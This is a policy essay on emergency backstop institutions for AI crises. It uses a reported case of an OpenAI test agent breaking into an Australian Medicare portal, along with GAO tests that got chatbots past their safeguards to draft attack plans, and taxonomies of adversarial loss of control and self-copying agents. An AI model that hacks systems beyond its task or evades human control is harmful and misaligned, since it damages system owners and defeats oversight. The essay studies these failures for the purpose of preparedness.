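# Backstop institutions for AI crises: designing an emergency response for when preventive regulation fails

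## What a backstop institution for AI would be

A backstop institution for artificial intelligence is a standing body, or an arrangement among existing bodies, that acts once preventive rules have failed and an AI system is causing severe harm or is about to. Those rules cover tests before release, security duties and limits on use. Banking has both prevention and a backstop. Supervisors try to keep banks sound, and a separate legal procedure called resolution lets an authority take over a bank that fails and keep its essential functions running. Governments also have playbooks for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, judges that almost nothing comparable exists for AI.

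### The Medicare breach of 2026

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was internally testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as browsing websites and running code. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), a timeline drawn from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government health site, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI later wrote that the model had run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and created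 a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

OpenAI did not notice the intrusion for weeks. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review followed the revelation that OpenAI agents had hacked the technology firm Hugging Face in July. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email and three months after the breach itself.

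Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", and the published facts support that description. If the agent had been deleting records or copying itself onto other machines, the questions would have been who would be told and when, which official would decide that the problem was too big for one agency's IT staff, and who could order OpenAI to halt the run. By May 2026, a Royal Australian Air Force reading guide had already passed on a warning that Australia risked mishandling a major AI incident without a dedicated crisis plan, because its existing arrangements suited other hazards and left authority unclear.

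### Incident, emergency and crisis

The terms for such events have no agreed meaning. Nguyen's May 2025 explainer for The Future Society, *What is an artificial intelligence crisis*, takes its title from this problem. The most useful scale for designing a backstop has three levels, distinguished by who can still cope with the event.

An *incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or plainly could have, and which the organisations involved can handle by ordinary means. Incidents include *near misses*, which could have caused serious harm but did not. An *emergency* is an incident so severe or fast-moving that ordinary means no longer suffice and some authority has to take exceptional measures quickly. A *crisis* is an emergency that has grown beyond what the authorities in charge can handle, usually because the harm is spreading across sectors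 or borders. The Medicare breach was an incident. It would have been an emergency for Australia if the agent had wiped the system that pays Medicare claims and kept getting back in. If the same agent were doing this in the hospitals, banks and power grids of several countries, it would be a crisis.

If a scale measures severity by ability to cope, the same event can be an incident in a large country and a crisis in a small one. This is awkward but seems tolerable, since the scale is meant to settle who acts.

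*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* draws the lines differently. It reserves "emergency" for extraordinary events that risk severe cross-border harm and exceed any single country's capacity to respond, which is roughly a crisis in the sense above. The article also proposes that the definition cover events in which AI involvement is only suspected, so that governments can act without waiting for forensic certainty, which may never come. That idea is worth keeping at every level, because the first hours of an AI failure may look like an ordinary outage or hack.

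*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) grades only loss-of-control events. Following the 2026 International AI Safety Report, it defines these as events in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Its three severity classes are based on the measures that containment would take. For a hostile system, Class 0 calls for closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems. Class 1 calls for shutting down networks and denying the system computing power. At Class 2, the authorities shut down power or production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Responders who know the class therefore know what to do. However, the Medicare breach falls below Class 0, and early warnings will mostly come from events of about that size.

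China's authorities instead class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, as another hazard for the state's emergency planners, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an incident. In December 2025 a closed meeting in London brought together 36 experts from 12 countries, and The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) records where definitions diverge. Some require proven damage, while others include near misses and hazards. Some cover only accidents and malfunctions, while others add deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended. Another question is whether to include slow, diffuse harm, such as rapid job losses from automation. Under a strict damage test the Medicare breach barely counts, although it was valuable to Australia only as a warning. There was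 support at the meeting for a broad definition with duties that grow with severity, from voluntary channels for near misses to compulsory reports for severe incidents. A backstop has good reason to include misuse too, because responders in the first hour often cannot tell an attack from a malfunction. Job losses may be grave, but they fit a backstop badly because there is no immediate event to contain.

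### The incident-response cycle

Emergency planning for AI is new. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, appeared only in July 2025, and Gruetzemacher dates the most relevant work to a single year. Most of that work follows a computer security cycle that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set out in a 2012 guide: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review after the event. The guide is for organisations that defend their own machines. Each step would be harder for a public body, because it would be defending other people's machines against a system that a third party runs.

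**Preparation** means having the contact point, legal authority and experts in place before an incident, and knowing which AI systems are in use and where. The Future Society notes that investigators often cannot determine which system was involved in an incident, how someone had modified it or where else it might be running. Services Australia had prepared a mailbox and a daily routine for reading it. That is reasonable for tips from the public but much too slow when a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) reports that its agent has broken in.

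**Detection and analysis** depend on evidence held mostly by the developer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A public body therefore needs to be told about incidents, which is the purpose of reporting laws, and needs the skill to check the reports. It also has to check whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. Each recipient saw one intrusion, but a body that received all the notices could have seen whether they formed a pattern.

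**Containment** stops an incident from spreading or continuing. Services Australia could patch or close its own portal, but the agent was running under OpenAI's control, so only OpenAI could stop it. For a system operating at global scale, Gruetzemacher lists five things that responders could cut off: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and electric power. Private companies or other governments own most of them. When several systems have gone out of control by accident, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic, preset halts designed for a quick reset. When a system is actively working against the responders, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate action through a planned series of escalating measures.

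**Eradication** removes the cause, so that the trouble does not resume when containment ends. For an ordinary software flaw, this means applying a patch and testing it. Gruetzemacher, writing about future systems, warns that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices or restart itself once restrictions relax. The public body has to decide how much proof of removal is enough, and do so under pressure, because every hour of a large shutdown also does harm.

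**Recovery** restores services, preferably in a less fragile form. After the breach, the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved from its old system to the government's better-protected open-data site. That was easy because the portal mattered little. Recovery is much harder when a hospital or bank has come to rely on the system that responders switched off.

**Review** means finding out what went wrong and changing the arrangements. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Australia commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, but has not published the full report, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Services Australia helped carry out the review, if Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is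 correct. An agency whose unread inbox was part of the problem should give evidence to such a review rather than help conduct it. Without the findings, nobody outside government can judge whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

### Four things a backstop is not

Australia's main response to the Medicare breach was a new regulator. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reported in November that the regulator would be able to penalise AI companies, and that the coming laws would make independent evaluation of their models possible. These are the powers of **preventive regulation**. A fine gives a company a reason to take care beforehand, but it does not stop a system that is already running. The Future Society makes the same point about the United States, where California and New York now require companies to report AI incidents but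 no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. One agency could handle both prevention and emergency response, but the two jobs would have different staff and timescales.

A **company's own incident team** most closely resembles the backstop, and will usually know more. By October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search around 50 petabytes of data for past misbehaviour by its agents, using some 7,000 dedicated processors. Few governments could match that. But OpenAI also chose when to tell others about the breach, and it waited 29 days after documenting it, while the hole in the portal stayed open. According to Information Age, Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but conceded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Companies naturally want to wait for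 the facts, but waiting is bad for whoever owns the server. A company's team also can't give orders to a rival developer or a power utility. Both kinds of team belong to the response layer, meaning all the bodies, plans and powers that act after prevention fails, but the backstop is at the centre of that layer because it can decide for everyone.

**Liability** comes afterwards, when courts decide who pays or is punished, and it may not come at all. The Australian taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed an offence, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. By November the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. HeadTopics also states that the agent broke no current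 law, but that does not follow from the absence of an investigation. In civil claims, most legal systems require the victim to prove that a particular party was negligent, and The Future Society points out that this requirement becomes nearly insurmountable when harm arises from the combined decisions of a developer, an integrator and a user, none of whom was careless alone.

Australia is considering an offence of failing to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model. The threat of prosecution might well make developers more careful, but it might also make their lawyers slower to approve the first report of an incident. This is presumably why companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties.

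**General societal resilience** is the capacity to absorb a shock whatever its cause, through measures such as spare power, food reserves and well-defended websites. It works even if nobody has decided that an emergency exists. Gruetzemacher links it to emergency response in two ways. First, a response plan is useless where control can't be regained, so only hardening infrastructure beforehand can help, by making that situation harder to reach. Second, officials are more likely to order a network shutdown if they know the country can live through it. The second claim is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about how officials weigh consequences, not on observation of what they have done. Resilience makes a shutdown less disruptive, but someone with the authority still has to order it.

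### What any backstop needs

A government considering a backstop must first decide whether a standing body is worth its cost. It must then decide which crises the body will handle, because a team that can track a rogue agent through a computer network is the wrong team for a bank run. Whatever form the body takes, it needs five things.

A backstop institution needs *information*, early enough to act on and from people who may prefer to withhold it. It needs a *decision rule* that sets out who may declare an emergency and on what evidence. The rule can include triggers, which are conditions set in advance that oblige someone to report, escalate or act. In September, Services Australia took five days to confirm a vulnerability, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator didn't hear of it until several days later. A trigger tied to the words "an OpenAI model" in the first email could have cut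 that delay to hours. The institution also needs *legal powers*, at least to demand records and order a halt. Without them, better information achieves little. The Future Society says that reporting duties without a means of enforcement lead to faster documentation of incidents but don't prevent them.

*Operational capacity* means the people, equipment and standing agreements needed to carry out an order, keep essential services going while it is in force and restore them later. A backstop can borrow much of this capacity, and its place within a government largely determines whom it can borrow from. Some of the capacity may be abroad, as it was in June, when the server was Australian and the agent's operator was American. The London institute Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, could extend its crisis arrangements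 to financial shocks caused by AI, and that the UN's office for digital technology could write protocols for cross-border incidents.

The last need is *accountability*. A body that can switch off a data centre or a payment network can do great damage by mistake, and a government could turn the same power on a company or a critic it dislikes. Rehearsals catch some of the mistakes before a real emergency. The usual protections against abuse are emergency orders that lapse unless somebody renews them, courts that can hear a challenge quickly, and a published account of what the body did and why.

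## Deciding whether an emergency backstop is worth building

Australia answered the Medicare breach mainly by planning tighter regulation of developers. Good regulation reduces the number of emergencies, so a government needs a reason to also pay for a body that spends most of its time waiting. Mengesha (2026), a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, offers one in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Frontier developers' safety policies set out the tests and safeguards they will apply to their own models, and Mengesha objects that these policies assume prevention will hold. When it doesn't, developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and regulators will be discussing their responses for the first time, or acting without knowing how the others reason.

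### How often good prevention fails

Mengesha argues that even extremely high reliability, such as 99%, is unlikely to contain every failure in a complex system. Suppose that 100 major model releases each carry an independent 1% chance of a serious failure. The chance that all 100 go well is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Raising reliability to 99.9% cuts the chance of at least one failure to below 10%, but it climbs back to about 63% if the number of releases grows to 1,000.

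Assuming that failures are independent is optimistic, because models share training methods, code and suppliers. In the extreme case, all 100 releases succeed or fail together. The chance of any failure is then only 1%, but all 100 would fail at once. The average number of failures is still one, but instead of handling single failures, responders would face a rare event that overwhelms them.

These points don't prove that a backstop is worth building, because a 63% chance of failure is a reason to prepare only if preparation would reduce the harm. Mengesha accepts that expected-value calculations about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) still favor prevention, but argues that additional effort may do more good if it goes to response, which has received so little.

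### Who would pay for response capacity

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it, so everyone has a reason to let someone else pay. Mengesha argues that response capacity is a public good. A developer that slows a release or keeps a team on standby bears the cost itself, while the benefit goes to everyone a failure would have hurt. For the same reason, none of the organisations that OpenAI notified about its stray agents had much reason to pay alone for a body that would compare the notices.

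Companies also have reasons to avoid committing themselves. A developer that specifies exactly when it would halt a system gives up bargaining room with regulators and competitors. If the condition is too sensitive, false alarms create pressure to relax it. Monitoring also needs steady funding. Without it, Mengesha writes, monitoring is reduced to periodic check-ins that provide no warning. These then look like poor value, which makes further cuts more likely.

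Mengesha cites a laboratory game about climate change as evidence that people underinvest even when they understand the stakes. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and announced non-binding pledges.

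The average threshold was always 150 chips, but the experimenters varied how precisely the students knew the threshold. Some groups knew it was exactly 150. For the others, a computer drew it afterwards from a range of 145 to 155, 140 to 160, 135 to 165, or 100 to 200.

The theory predicts that behaviour will change suddenly between the first two ranges. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. When the range is ten chips wide, one more chip cuts the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to a player who stands to lose €15. Paying is worthwhile as long as the others pay too. When the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75 to its buyer, so a self-interested player won't buy it even if everybody else contributes in full, although it would be worth €7.50 to the group of ten. The break-even width is €15 divided by €0.95, or 15.8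 chips.

The students behaved much as predicted. With a known threshold, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In the 145–155 range, four of ten groups contributed enough to be certain of safety, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of it. All the groups in the 140–160 and 135–165 ranges suffered the loss. In the widest range, one group of ten lowered the probability of disaster, by seven percent. Players also kept their pledges less often under uncertainty. When the threshold was certain, 98% gave at least what they had pledged, but only 18% did so in the widest range.

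Mengesha reads slightly too much into this by attributing the collapse to uncertainty about where a threshold lies or what crossing it would do. Barrett and Dannenberg report that uncertainty about the consequences leaves cooperation unaffected. Mengesha also explains the collapse by players' doubts about how others will respond, and proposes that organisations show each other their plans in advance. The students did exchange plans, but this did not prevent the collapse in the wider ranges, because there a selfish player gains by holding back whatever the others do. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that such cases need enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

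The result is also less general than the original numbers suggest. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, cite several later experiments in which uncertainty reduced contributions. In their own experiment, though, uncertainty made a significant difference only when the average threshold was high.

The game is also difficult to apply to backstops because the players were paying to *prevent* a disaster, so the experiments give as much reason to expect too little prevention as too little response. They do support public provision. A national government can solve the collective-action problem at home by taxing everyone and building the capacity itself, but the problem remains between governments.

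### Comparing prevention with response

A simple model shows when a better response is worth more than better prevention:

expected loss = pL[u + (1 − u)(1 − r)]

Here p is the chance that prevention fails, and L is the loss if it fails and nobody responds. Of those failures, u is the share that no response could help with. For the remaining failures, r is the share of the loss that responders avert. The bracket adds together the loss that no response could reduce and the part of the remaining loss that responders don't avert.

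For illustration, let p be 10%, L be 100 and r be 0.2, so responders avert a fifth of the loss where they can act at all. The government can either double r to 0.4 or cut p to 8%, at the same cost.

| Share of failures beyond response (u) | Expected loss at the start | Saved by raising r to 0.4 | Saved by cutting p to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

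The better response saves more than prevention if responders can do something about every failure. But prevention saves more once the share of failures they can do nothing about, u, exceeds one sixth, which is not very high.

The order matters only when the two measures compete for the same money. Otherwise, each is worth funding if it saves more than it costs. If L is $10 billion, doubling r saves an expected $200 million when u is zero and $100 million when u is 0.5. Doing both saves slightly less than the sum of the two figures in the table (3.2 instead of 3.6 when u is zero), because better prevention leaves less for responders to do.

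Much of the disagreement about backstops is about u. Two people can agree that a serious AI failure has a 10% chance and still disagree about whether to build a backstop. One puts u close to zero because they expect failures to look like the Medicare breach on a larger scale, with stolen data, broken services and agents that somebody can eventually switch off. The other puts u close to one because they expect a system that outwits its operators and leaves them no second attempt. More evidence about how often models misbehave would not resolve their disagreement, because that is evidence about p.

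The worst failures also make up a larger share of the total loss than of the total number of failures. Suppose only one failure in ten is beyond response, but it does ten times as much damage as each of the others. It then accounts for just over half of the total loss, so u is about 0.53. Someone who thinks the irreversible failure is human extinction will put u near one, even if such failures are a small minority. Past incidents can't settle the value of u either, because they involved weaker systems than the ones in dispute.

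*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) uses a related model for extinction risks. To cause extinction, a threat has to get past three layers: prevention, response, and resilience, meaning humanity's ability to survive a global catastrophe. The probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities of getting past each layer. Halving any one of them halves the probability of extinction, so a planner should look for the one that is easiest to halve. Once a large asteroid has struck, its chance of getting past the response is close to 100% and very hard to reduce, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids beforehand and to securing food. Where every layer has a decent chance of stopping the threat, the paper recommends spending on all three, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer soon run out.

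### Objections to a backstop

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. It is a common complaint about bank rescues, and it also applies to AI backstops. A developer that expects a public team to contain its agents might test them less and release them sooner. In the illustrative case with u at zero, p would have to rise from 10% to 13.3% to cancel the benefit of doubling r. With u at 0.5, a rise to 11.25% would be enough, and half of the additional failures would be impossible to contain.

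We can only guess how far developers would behave like this. Managers who expect an intervention to shut down their product and reduce revenue have little reason to invite one. The developer gains only what quick containment saves it in damages, and a government can offset that gain by charging it for the response. Mengesha proposes that companies post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when one of their own declared triggers was met. This is only a partial answer, because it penalises a slow response but not the carelessness that caused the failure. Legislators are harder to deal with, because they may treat the backstop as an excuse for weak rules, and no bond applies to them.

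A backstop that exists only on paper is worse, because people relax and p rises while r stays the same. Mengesha concedes that organisations may mistake filed plans for sufficient preparation, or file detailed plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. As a safeguard, Mengesha proposes continuing to review the arrangements, using drills and real incidents. This seems right, but it depends on funding that is easy to cut in a quiet year. A government that won't pay for drills should probably avoid announcing a backstop, though it should still staff a phone line.

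Response also competes with prevention for skilled people. Few specialists can read an AI agent's logs and work out what it did, and the teams that test models before release want the same people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues partly support this objection, because they recommend spreading money across the layers only when the total budget is fairly large. A small country with a handful of experts may do better to put them all into one layer and rely on other countries for the rest. The case for some response spending is stronger in a larger country. Mengesha writes that work on AI governance is heavily concentrated on prevention and that coordination in a crisis is its least developed part, so the first improvements there should be cheap. Response staff can also help improve the tests between emergencies, because investigating incidents shows them what the tests missed.

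This worry also has a political version. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that spending on societal resilience after a disaster could defuse the public anger that might otherwise have restrained AI development. That could happen, but the post's main example doesn't support it. The post says that society invested surprisingly little in resilience after COVID-19, even though effective measures were available. If governments funded neither resilience nor prevention, spending on resilience can't have crowded out prevention.

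Some AI failures may be impossible to respond to, because the system does its damage in seconds or secures its position before anyone notices. *Will there be warning shots?*, an If Anyone Builds It supplement to a book about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), argues that humanity has essentially lost once a hostile superintelligence exists. A response team would be useless in that scenario, which corresponds to setting u to one in the model, where the response saves nothing. Other failures, such as a hacked hospital or a runaway trading agent, would still need someone to deal with them, whatever superintelligence might later do.

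Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that what counts as too fast depends on the responders' capabilities, which preparation can improve. An automatic circuit breaker can stop a failure that would be over before a committee met, which moves that failure out of u. They also advise planners to make sure that the emergency doesn't disable the response, for instance by not keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. This advice matters more when an AI agent can read its operators' files.

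The last objection is that only a halt to development would be enough. Barnett and Scher (2025) defend this view in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that companies are on course to build superintelligence without a reliable way to control it, and that by default this will lead to a loss of control that probably ends in human extinction. If they are right, a body that acts only after prevention fails would act too late, and its existence might even make continued development look safe.

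Barnett and Scher's own plan nevertheless includes a good deal of standing capacity. Before a halt, they want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to stop dangerous AI development on demand, including the means to monitor AI projects and enforce restrictions on them. They also list, as an open research question, what emergency response plan governments and AI projects should have. An inspectorate that can find a data centre and order it to stop is useful on either view of the risk. The disagreement is over when to use it. Barnett and Scher want to stop before a dangerous system exists, while a backstop acts when harm is under way or about to begin. A government that accepted their argument would still need responders to deal with misuse of the models already in circulation and with anyone who broke the halt.

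### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people would postpone the question because they think a sufficiently alarming accident, known in AI policy as a warning shot, will produce the political will for good rules. Mengesha notes that many researchers expect costly measures to become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses. There is some precedent for this. After a poor international response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, aid agencies adopted their current system, in which a lead organisation takes charge of each part of an emergency response, such as shelter or health.

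But a disaster can also prompt the wrong response, or none. The LessWrong post puts the toll of COVID-19 at between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, yet stockpiles, wastewater monitoring and cleaner indoor air are still lacking. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts how the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 led to a burst of US policy and funding to speed up American research. An AI disaster blamed on a foreign rival could easily speed up AI research in the same way.

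*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for a useful warning shot. The event must be likely to happen, and to happen early enough. It must be visceral, sudden and unexpected, and people must attribute it to AI. It must turn them against further AI development, and a workable policy must be ready. Real events meet these conditions unevenly, and cyberattacks on infrastructure suggest that severity alone is a poor guide to how much attention an event will get. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage, yet it caused petrol queues and panic buying and prompted a White House response.

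These conditions are stricter than a backstop requires, because the post counts an event as successful only if it leads to restraints on AI development that reduce existential risk. If a blackout led a government to create a competent emergency team, the blackout would not meet that standard, but the government would still be better prepared. A disaster might therefore be more likely to produce a backstop than a halt, though the backstop might be designed for the wrong emergency. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly argues that a system clumsy enough to cause a visible, survivable accident will be much weaker than superintelligence, so the preventive measures that follow may be aimed at the weaker system.

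Timing is the other weakness. Hurlstone and colleagues tested late warnings with 750 participants in groups of five. Over ten rounds the groups paid tokens into a common account, and if the total missed a threshold, each player lost 90% of their remaining tokens. Some groups began with a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens, then halfway through received a surprise warning that it was now close to 150. Their contributions jumped, but their totals were not significantly higher than those of groups that had faced a vague range of 100 to 200 from the start. Catching up was hard partly because a group could pay in at most 100 tokens during the last five rounds, so one that had contributed 60 by the halfway point needed another 90 to reach 150. A warning about AI could arrive just as late for a government that has to pass a law, recruit specialists and negotiate access to data centres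 before it can act.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same uncertainty. It argues that if the default reaction could plausibly go either way, preparation could make a large difference to the outcome. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that people recognise a disaster as a warning only if they already understand what it would mean. Both points favour early preparation, including definitions, draft legislation and a list of people to call. The opportunity to act may also pass without a disaster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), drawing on the history of internet governance, warns that early design choices shape later problems and that the chance to set good rules may not last. In an emergency, ministers will probably use a plan that already exists, which could be the plan for a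 backstop.

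## Choosing which crises the institution must handle

The designers of a backstop institution have to specify which emergencies it covers. For each plausible scenario, they can ask how fast the harm would spread, who would see it first, whether it would cross borders and whether anyone could reverse it. The speed determines whether people would have time to make decisions or a halt would have to be automatic. Whoever is likely to see the harm first must be able to reach the institution. The institution also needs contacts abroad for harm that crosses borders, and it is justified in acting on weaker evidence when nobody could reverse the harm.

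Most of the scenarios fall into three groups: misuse, loss of control, and *cascading failure*, in which one component breaks and the failure spreads to everything that depends on it.

### Misuse

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, two of the chatbots produced information for a mass-casualty bombing and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered safeguards on all four but got past them. GAO acknowledges the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans in hours instead of weeks or months.

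The comparison with weeks or months is the weakest part. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO did not compare the chatbots with ordinary internet searches, and that some answers contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. GAO also agreed with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators added to the plans using outside sources and their own experience. The tests show that a determined user could get dangerous help from all four products at the time, but how much that help would improve a real attacker's chances of success is still unknown.

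What the companies noticed matters more to a designer. They did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), so they had no reason to watch these accounts more closely than others. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A chatbot's operator may be the only one able to spot a plot before the police do, and it can easily miss it.

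Police already know how to deal with a bomb plot. An AI institution could add a fast route from the company to the police and ask other developers whether the same person had approached them.

Sharing information between developers would also help against cyberattacks. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack with stolen passwords. Each service's operator could have seen only the attacker's activity on its own service. A national cyber agency would normally lead the defence, while the AI institution would get the developers to cut off the attacker and hand over their logs.

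Biological misuse, which the chatbot tests did not cover, would look quite different. If someone used a model to help make a dangerous pathogen, the release might go unnoticed until patients reached hospitals days or weeks later. By then travellers could have carried the infection abroad, and no authority could recall it. Doctors would probably see the crisis before any AI company did, and health agencies would have to lead. The AI institution would have the narrower job of finding out from the developer what the model had told the attacker, which might help to identify the pathogen, and making sure that nobody else could get the same help.

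### Failures that cascade

On 21 October 2026 the programmers who maintain PHP, a language that helps run about 70% of the world's websites, released a fix for two critical flaws that could have let an attacker enter a server without a password. Government sites from Australia to Finland went offline while staff installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026), and the US National Security Agency told organisations to patch immediately or disconnect. The danger was somewhat smaller than the 70% figure suggests, because only sites that ran PHP on their own servers were at risk and many large platforms stayed online.

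Researchers had used AI to find flaws that people had overlooked for more than a decade, and no AI system had failed. But the episode shows what a responder faces in a cascade, when thousands of unconnected organisations have the same emergency on the same day. Next time, the shared component could be a widely used AI model, if a faulty update made it unreliable in hospitals, banks and ministries at once. Restoring the previous version might take only hours, but it would not undo the decisions people had already made on the faulty version's advice.

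The PHP flaws also came with unusually long warning. Researchers discovered them in late August and kept them from the public until a fix was ready, according to Scripps News' *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw*. McHugh and Burrows (2026) report in *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* that OpenAI had led a coalition that worked on the problem for two months. A public body that knew in August could have listed the essential services running PHP and decided which to patch first. But each additional person who knows of a flaw could leak it. After the announcement there was little time left. Within days, the head of the internet company Cloudflare said that its network had seen millions of attempts to exploit the flaws.

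Cyber agencies managed this emergency, and an AI institution that tried to take over would mostly have duplicated their work. It could instead have helped by making early contact with the developers whose models were finding the flaws. It might have to do so often, since The Straits Times reports that the number of software vulnerabilities discovered in 2026 was on track to roughly double the previous year's record.

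### Loss of control

Police, health ministries and cyber agencies can lead on most of the scenarios so far, but no agency is the obvious lead for loss of control. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also found that detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent validation. Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor, because people can modify and run them with limited oversight.

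Gruetzemacher's May 2026 taxonomy is the most developed way to sort these cases. It first separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. It then divides the extremely costly cases into *adversarial* loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally seeks to undermine human control, and *accidental* loss of control, which results from the way systems and institutions fit together. Accidental cases would include trading agents draining a market before anyone can intervene, or a society losing the skill to manage without AI after depending on it for a long time.

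Within each branch, Gruetzemacher classifies crises by how deeply the AI is embedded in infrastructure and by a second measure. For adversarial crises, the second measure is how capable the system is. A very capable system that has only just escaped still depends on a few machines that responders can identify, so for a short time it is relatively easy to stop. A swarm of weaker agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and home devices is difficult to stop because there are too many places to look, even though no single agent is formidable. For accidental crises, the second measure is how fast events move and how tightly the systems are connected. A fast failure between systems that are not deeply embedded resembles a stock-market flash crash. Gradual dependence over many years, which Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", is as poorly suited to a backstop as job losses from automation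 are, and legislators should deal with it.

No response plan can help with Gruetzemacher's "impossible" cases, so the useful work is to turn them into extremely costly ones beforehand. Possible measures include hardware that won't let autonomous machines act without cryptographic authorisation, and physical switches under human control that can quickly shut down energy infrastructure. These are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a far more intelligent system couldn't get around. In the earlier model of expected loss, this work lowers u, the share of failures beyond response.

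This is sound advice about where to spend money, but it would be a dangerous instruction for responders. Nobody will know during an event that control is impossible to regain, and a team that concludes this too soon will abandon a case where it might have regained control. Gruetzemacher allows that containment might hold off an irrecoverable situation for a while, which is another reason to keep trying. Responders should therefore treat every case as recoverable and use the plan for the worst adversarial case if they have to.

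The taxonomy also leaves out detection and verification, which responders need before they can choose a branch. The attack on Hugging Face is the best available test of whether they could have chosen the right one in time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

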